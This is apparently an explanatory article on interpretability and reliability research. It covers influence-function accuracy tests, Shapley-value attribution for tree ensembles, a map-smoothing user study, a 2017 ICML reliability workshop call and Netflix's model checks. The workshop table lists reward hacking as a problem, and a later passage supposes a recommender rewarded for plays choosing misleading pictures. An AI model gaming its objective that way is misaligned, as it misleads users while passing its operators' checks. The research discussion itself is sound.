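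Ilyas and Engstrom retrained the model many times, each time without a random 1% of the data, and compared the order of the predicted losses with the order of the real ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For a fine-tuned (further trained) language model with two billion parameters, it scored 0.97, and the alternatives did no better than chance. The straight-line estimate can therefore work well in deep networks if it accounts for how the model was actually trained. The scores fell as more data was removed, as expected for such an estimate. The method also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for every test example studied.

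Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that MAGIC worked poorly over full training runs of small language models. Over a run of 30,518 steps from scratch, the numbers in the calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, that compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and almost half of the influence scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth gave usable numbers, but they scored only 0.17 and 0.22 when checked against retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the results of the same check were between 0.86 and 0.99.

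They also found that the ranking of individual pieces of text did not carry over to a second run with a different random seed, with correlations of at most 0.09. A hospital could accept this limitation when investigating an error by its current model, but it could not rely on such a ranking to choose data for its next one. Broader patterns did carry over. In both runs, for example, worked arithmetic examples were overrepresented among the most influential texts.

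Random variation also means that leave-one-out retraining takes a lot of computation to do well. *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds and 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing just 50 examples from a small language model's training data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to test whether influential examples are relevant. They trained language models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical feature or fact, then studied cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Using the best method for each feature, between 30% and 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained it, with the lowest share for reflexives such as "himself" and the highest for phrases like "there are few". For facts, the share was at most 35%. A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time. Many of the other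 influential sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". A low share therefore does not prove that the estimates were wrong, but developers often won't find where a model learned a fact by reading the list of influential sentences.

### Which claims have lasted

Koh and Liang's results for convex models have held up, and Ilyas and Engstrom still describe influence estimates for such models as near-perfect. The dispute affects less of the 2017 paper than it might seem, because the spam and hospital models were both logistic regressions, and retraining only the top layer of Inception amounts to fitting another.

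The claim that the estimates "remain accurate" as the assumptions behind them weaken was true of the network with 2,616 parameters but not of deep networks in general. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. Tracing predictions to training data has become an active field, as Koh and Liang hoped, but researchers mostly compute influence in other ways.

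They left open how to estimate the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital. Basu and colleagues noted that influence functions can be accurate for groups in convex models. But *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard method misses interactions between a group's members because it adds up their separate effects. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. Removing the 4 doesn't change the mean and removing the 10 lowers it by 1.5, but removing both lowers it by 2.

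## The two workshops: algorithm tests, a user study and running systems

Koh gave one of the three invited talks at WHI on Thursday 10 August. The other speakers were David Sontag of MIT and Tony Jebara, who worked at Netflix and was the conference's general chair. Jebara also joined Kim, Varshney and Bernhard Schölkopf for the closing panel, which Weller moderated.

The proceedings published by ICML contain nine papers. Two are the conceptual papers by Dhurandhar and colleagues and by Weller. Another describes a method that explains a game-playing agent by writing a short program that behaves like it, and a fourth explains why a learning system asks people to label some examples and not others. Three more present a way to find features that a classifier uses in combination, a way to find hidden yes-or-no features in data, and a set of ambiguous stories on which a program must ask questions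 and explain why. The last two address problems from Sunday's tutorial: how to divide credit among features that interact, and whether a formal measure of interpretability agrees with what people can do.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

A tree ensemble is a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Researchers and companies used these models widely, and packages such as XGBoost could report each feature's importance. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that these reports could be badly misleading, because a feature's reported importance can go down when the model changes to rely on it more.

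Their example is a pair of small trees that score patients on two symptoms, fever and cough. Half of patients have each symptom, independently of the other. Model A gives 80 to a patient with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Model B gives the same scores plus 10 for a cough, so cough matters more in Model B than in Model A. A patient with both symptoms gets 90, one with only a cough gets 10, and everyone else gets 0.

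The average score in Model A is 20, and a patient with both symptoms scores 80, which is 60 points above average. XGBoost explained a single prediction by following the patient down the tree and crediting each symptom with the change in the average score at its split. Model A splits on fever first. Patients with a fever average 40, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets the remaining 40. Model B splits on cough first, because cough is now the more informative symptom. The overall average in Model B is 25 and patients with a cough average 50, so cough gets 25 points and fever gets 40. Cough's credit falls from 40 to 25 because cough has moved up the tree, and the symptom that comes last gets all the extra credit for the combination.

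The usual measure of a feature's importance over a whole data set is the reduction in squared error at its splits, and it has the same fault. For cough, it falls from 800 in Model A to 625 in Model B.

Lundberg and Lee's remedy was to use Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every order in which someone could learn the features.

| Order of learning | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model B | Cough, Model B |
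|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Cough first | 40 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough now gets more credit in Model B, as it should. In general, with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's average output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the bookseller in Kim's quiz, the same averaging splits the rise of 28 into about 5.33 for the number of books, 15.83 for the price and 6.83 for the currency rate.

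Lundberg and Lee also cited a proof, a stronger argument than the example, that only one way of giving each feature a number meets three conditions. The numbers and the average output must add up to the prediction. A missing feature must get zero. A feature's number must never fall when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect, a condition the older tree methods broke.

The proof depends on how a missing feature is represented, which matters when features are correlated. Suppose half of patients have both symptoms, the rest have neither, and a model gives 80 for a fever and ignores coughs. Learning only that a patient has a cough raises the expected score from 40 to 80, so the definition gives cough half the credit although the model never uses it. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm would give cough no credit, because it estimates the averages from the tree's branches, where cough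 doesn't appear. The definition and the algorithm agree on Models A and B, where the symptoms are independent, but users with correlated features need to know which of the two they are getting.

Using the formula directly also takes a lot of computation, because 100 features give about 10³⁰ sets to consider. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm in effect sends all the sets down the tree together and records what share of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. The computation grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature.

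Lundberg and Lee tested the method on 518 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease. A model with 300 trees predicted each participant's cognitive score from 200 measures of gene activity. They then grouped participants whose predictions had similar explanations, and measured how much of the variation in the real scores the groups accounted for. Groups based on the raw gene data did no better than random ones. Groups based on XGBoost's existing explanations did significantly better, and those based on Shapley values did better still. Explanations that add up to a predicted score should be good at separating high scores from low ones, so it is not surprising that both kinds beat the raw data. Comparing Shapley values with XGBoost's existing explanations is fairer, since both add up to the prediction. Nobody used either kind of explanation to carry out a task, so this was a functionally-grounded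 test.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) then ran a small user study, reported in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They showed Model A to 34 online workers and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split. Fewer people favoured fever, and fewer still favoured cough, as the older method does. But an equal split is the obvious answer because the two symptoms play identical roles in Model A, and a method that matches people's intuition may not help them make a decision.

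By the time of the 2018 paper, the method was part of both XGBoost and LightGBM, another popular package, and it could explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Lundberg and colleagues had also found a way to report interactions separately. For Model A, this gives 20 points to fever, 20 to cough and 20 to the combination, which is more informative than giving 30 to each symptom.

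### A formal measure and a study with people

*Interpretable Low-Dimensional Regression via Data-Adaptive Smoothing* (Tansey, Thomason and Scott, 2017) presents MVTV, a method for turning noisy map data, such as crime reports across a city, into a few areas of constant value that a lay audience can read. MVTV lays a grid over the map and chooses cell values that stay close to the data, with a penalty of λ for each unit of difference between neighbouring cells.

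The penalty creates the areas. Suppose two neighbouring cells hold one observation each, 2 and 3, and the cost of a misfit is half its square. With λ = 0.2, the best values are 2.2 and 2.8. Once λ reaches 0.5, both cells take the value 2.5 and merge. MVTV sets λ by testing predictions on held-out data, and uses a separate rule of thumb to set how fine the grid is.

Tansey and colleagues compared MVTV with CART, a standard decision-tree method, and CRISP, a 2016 method that penalises differences between whole rows and columns of the grid. All three smoothed a map of crimes reported in Austin, Texas, in 2014. The formal metric was the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better. It combines a model's error with a penalty for complexity, here the number of separate areas.

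Tansey and colleagues recruited 207 online workers for the human study and excluded 37 who failed a check with plain-coloured squares. Each worker saw seven-by-seven-cell patches of the map with the middle cell hidden and guessed its shade of grey. The workers saw two patches, each in four versions: the raw data and the output of each method. The researchers averaged the guesses for each version of a patch and calculated the squared difference between that average and the true value in the raw data.

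| Version of the map | AIC | Error of people's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| MVTV | 10,328 | 0.0275 |
| CART | 11,139 | 0.0324 |
| CRISP | 18,326 | 0.0399 |
| Raw data | not given | 0.0471 |

The three methods ranked in the same order on both measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted this kind of check before anyone relied on a formal stand-in, but this one is weak because three methods have only six possible orders, so the match could easily be luck. People did significantly better with MVTV than with the raw data, which was not true of CART or CRISP, but no smoothing method was significantly better than another. In their abstract, Tansey and colleagues nevertheless call MVTV "a more powerful and interpretable method" than its rivals.

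The guesses also may not have measured how well workers understood the map. A good smoothing method puts values near the true one around the hidden cell, so a worker who just copied the neighbouring cells would do well. Comparing the workers with a program that averages the visible cells would have helped to distinguish copying from understanding. Even so, the task had a right answer, which made it more informative than asking people which map they found clearest.

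### What the reliability workshop asked for

The call for papers for Friday's workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, had seven headings. Steinhardt and the other organisers wrote it a year after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and most of the headings closely resemble problems on that paper's list of five.

| Heading in the call | Typical question | Nearest problem of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
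| Robustness | How can a system cope with new or hostile inputs and corrupted data? | Distribution shift |
| Awareness | Can it signal when its predictions are no longer reliable? | Distribution shift |
| Adaptation | How should it respond to large changes in its environment? | Distribution shift |
| Monitoring | How can people judge whether a large system is working well? | Scalable oversight |
| Value alignment | How can it learn an objective that balances everything relevant? | Negative side effects |
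| Reward hacking | How can designers make an objective immune to it? | Reward hacking |
| Human factors | What if the people involved make poor choices or are hostile? | None |

The call split distribution shift, a single problem in the 2016 paper, into three, and listed hostile inputs beside it. Amodei and colleagues had mostly treated such inputs as a matter of security. Safe exploration had no separate heading, though the organisers asked whether a system could act conservatively in strange situations. The topic of value alignment matches the 2016 paper only loosely. Amodei and colleagues had mainly discussed how to limit the damage from an incomplete objective, whereas the organisers asked how a system could learn a better one and what it should do while still uncertain.

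The call also raised a problem that the hospital in the earlier examples could face. A system's behaviour can change the data it later learns from, for instance when users adjust their habits to it or try to game it. Reweighting old records, the standard remedy for distribution shift, does not account for how people respond to the model.

There is little record of how participants answered these questions. The ICML workshop book gives a description but no schedule, as it does for nine of that Friday's eleven workshops, and the conference's web page for the event lists no speakers or accepted papers. The previous edition, in Barcelona, had 29 papers, according to its co-sponsor CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk. Mądry and colleagues' well-known method for training networks to resist adversarial examples was on Thursday's programme at a different workshop, Principled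 Approaches to Deep Learning.

### Keeping Netflix's models working

The slides from one Friday workshop talk survive. In *Making Netflix Machine Learning Algorithms Reliable*, Jebara and Basilico (2017) described a service with more than 100 million members in over 190 countries. Its models ranked films, arranged each member's home page and chose which picture to show for a title. Netflix tested new models on some of its members, so a model had to be reliable before the company knew how well it performed.

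In ordinary testing, many members get the worse version while the company collects data, trains a model and runs the trial. Jebara and Basilico called this loss regret, and recommended bandit learning, in which the system learns as it goes. In the version they illustrated, the system starts with many hypotheses about what members like, picks one at random, acts on it, and then gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the result. It makes better choices more often over time, but keeps experimenting a little in case tastes change.

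Most of the talk was about routine failures. Netflix typically retrained its models daily, and any run could go wrong because a data feed had broken or the new model was worse than the last. Automatic checks compared each run with fixed limits and with previous runs. In one example, an abnormal number of training examples set off an alarm and stopped the system from publishing the model. Once a model was in use, other checks looked for impossible values (such as probabilities that did not add up to one), out-of-date models or inputs, and predictions that no longer matched what members did.

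Picture selection had to handle about 10 million requests per second, so Netflix worked out each member's pictures in advance. In a later talk description, Jebara put the load at more than 20 million. When a check failed, the system fell back on a simpler option. If a member's personal choice was missing, it showed the unpersonalised choice, and if that was missing too, it showed a default image.

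Netflix also caused failures on purpose, using a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down machines at random to make sure the service could survive it. Jebara and Basilico proposed doing something similar to training data by relabelling a small fraction of it as "unknown". The model would then learn what to do with a type it did not recognise, such as a new kind of row added to the home page before the model had seen any data about it. They advised this for any category that could gain new members, such as countries, but not for fixed ones such as days of the week.

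These are practical answers to the call's questions about awareness, adaptation and monitoring, and they come from a system in heavy use. The slides don't show how many bad models the checks stopped or missed, or how often they raised false alarms. Without those figures, or a comparison with a period before the checks, nobody outside the company can tell how much each remedy helped. Checks against previous runs could also miss a gradual decline that looks normal each day.

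The remedies suit Netflix partly because showing a default picture does little harm. A self-driving car at speed may have no equally safe fallback, just as stopping may be unsafe for the robot carrying a heavy box. The checks also assume that the objective is right. If a misleading picture persuaded more people to press play, a system rewarded for plays would be working as designed when it chose that picture, and checks on its data and probabilities would not detect the problem.

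Jebara's talk at WHI the day before, "Interpretability Through Causality", dealt with a failure that such checks cannot prevent. A model can predict well while people only observe, then go wrong when they act on its predictions. The asthma rule had the same problem. Shapley values would have shown correctly that asthma lowered the model's forecast, but not what would happen to asthmatic patients if doctors stopped treating them first.

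According to the abstract in the ICML programme, Netflix used causal methods in its messaging, marketing and promotion of original programmes. One of these methods, instrumental variables, relies on something that changes people's behaviour for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Suppose Netflix sends a random half of its members a prompt to watch a trailer. If 30% of that half watch it, against 10% of the rest, and the prompted half average 0.4 more hours of viewing than the rest, the estimated effect of the trailer is 0.4/0.2 = 2 hours for each person the prompt persuaded. Comparing people who watched the trailer with people who didn't would not isolate its effect, because keen viewers watch more trailers. The estimate is valid only if the prompt affects viewing through the trailer alone, which the data cannot fully confirm.

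Jebara said that causal models were often simpler than purely predictive ones, because they could drop misleading relationships, and that staff adopted them more widely. The abstract gives no figures for either claim. The reasoning for the first claim is sound, but a simple causal model can still be wrong if its assumptions are wrong.
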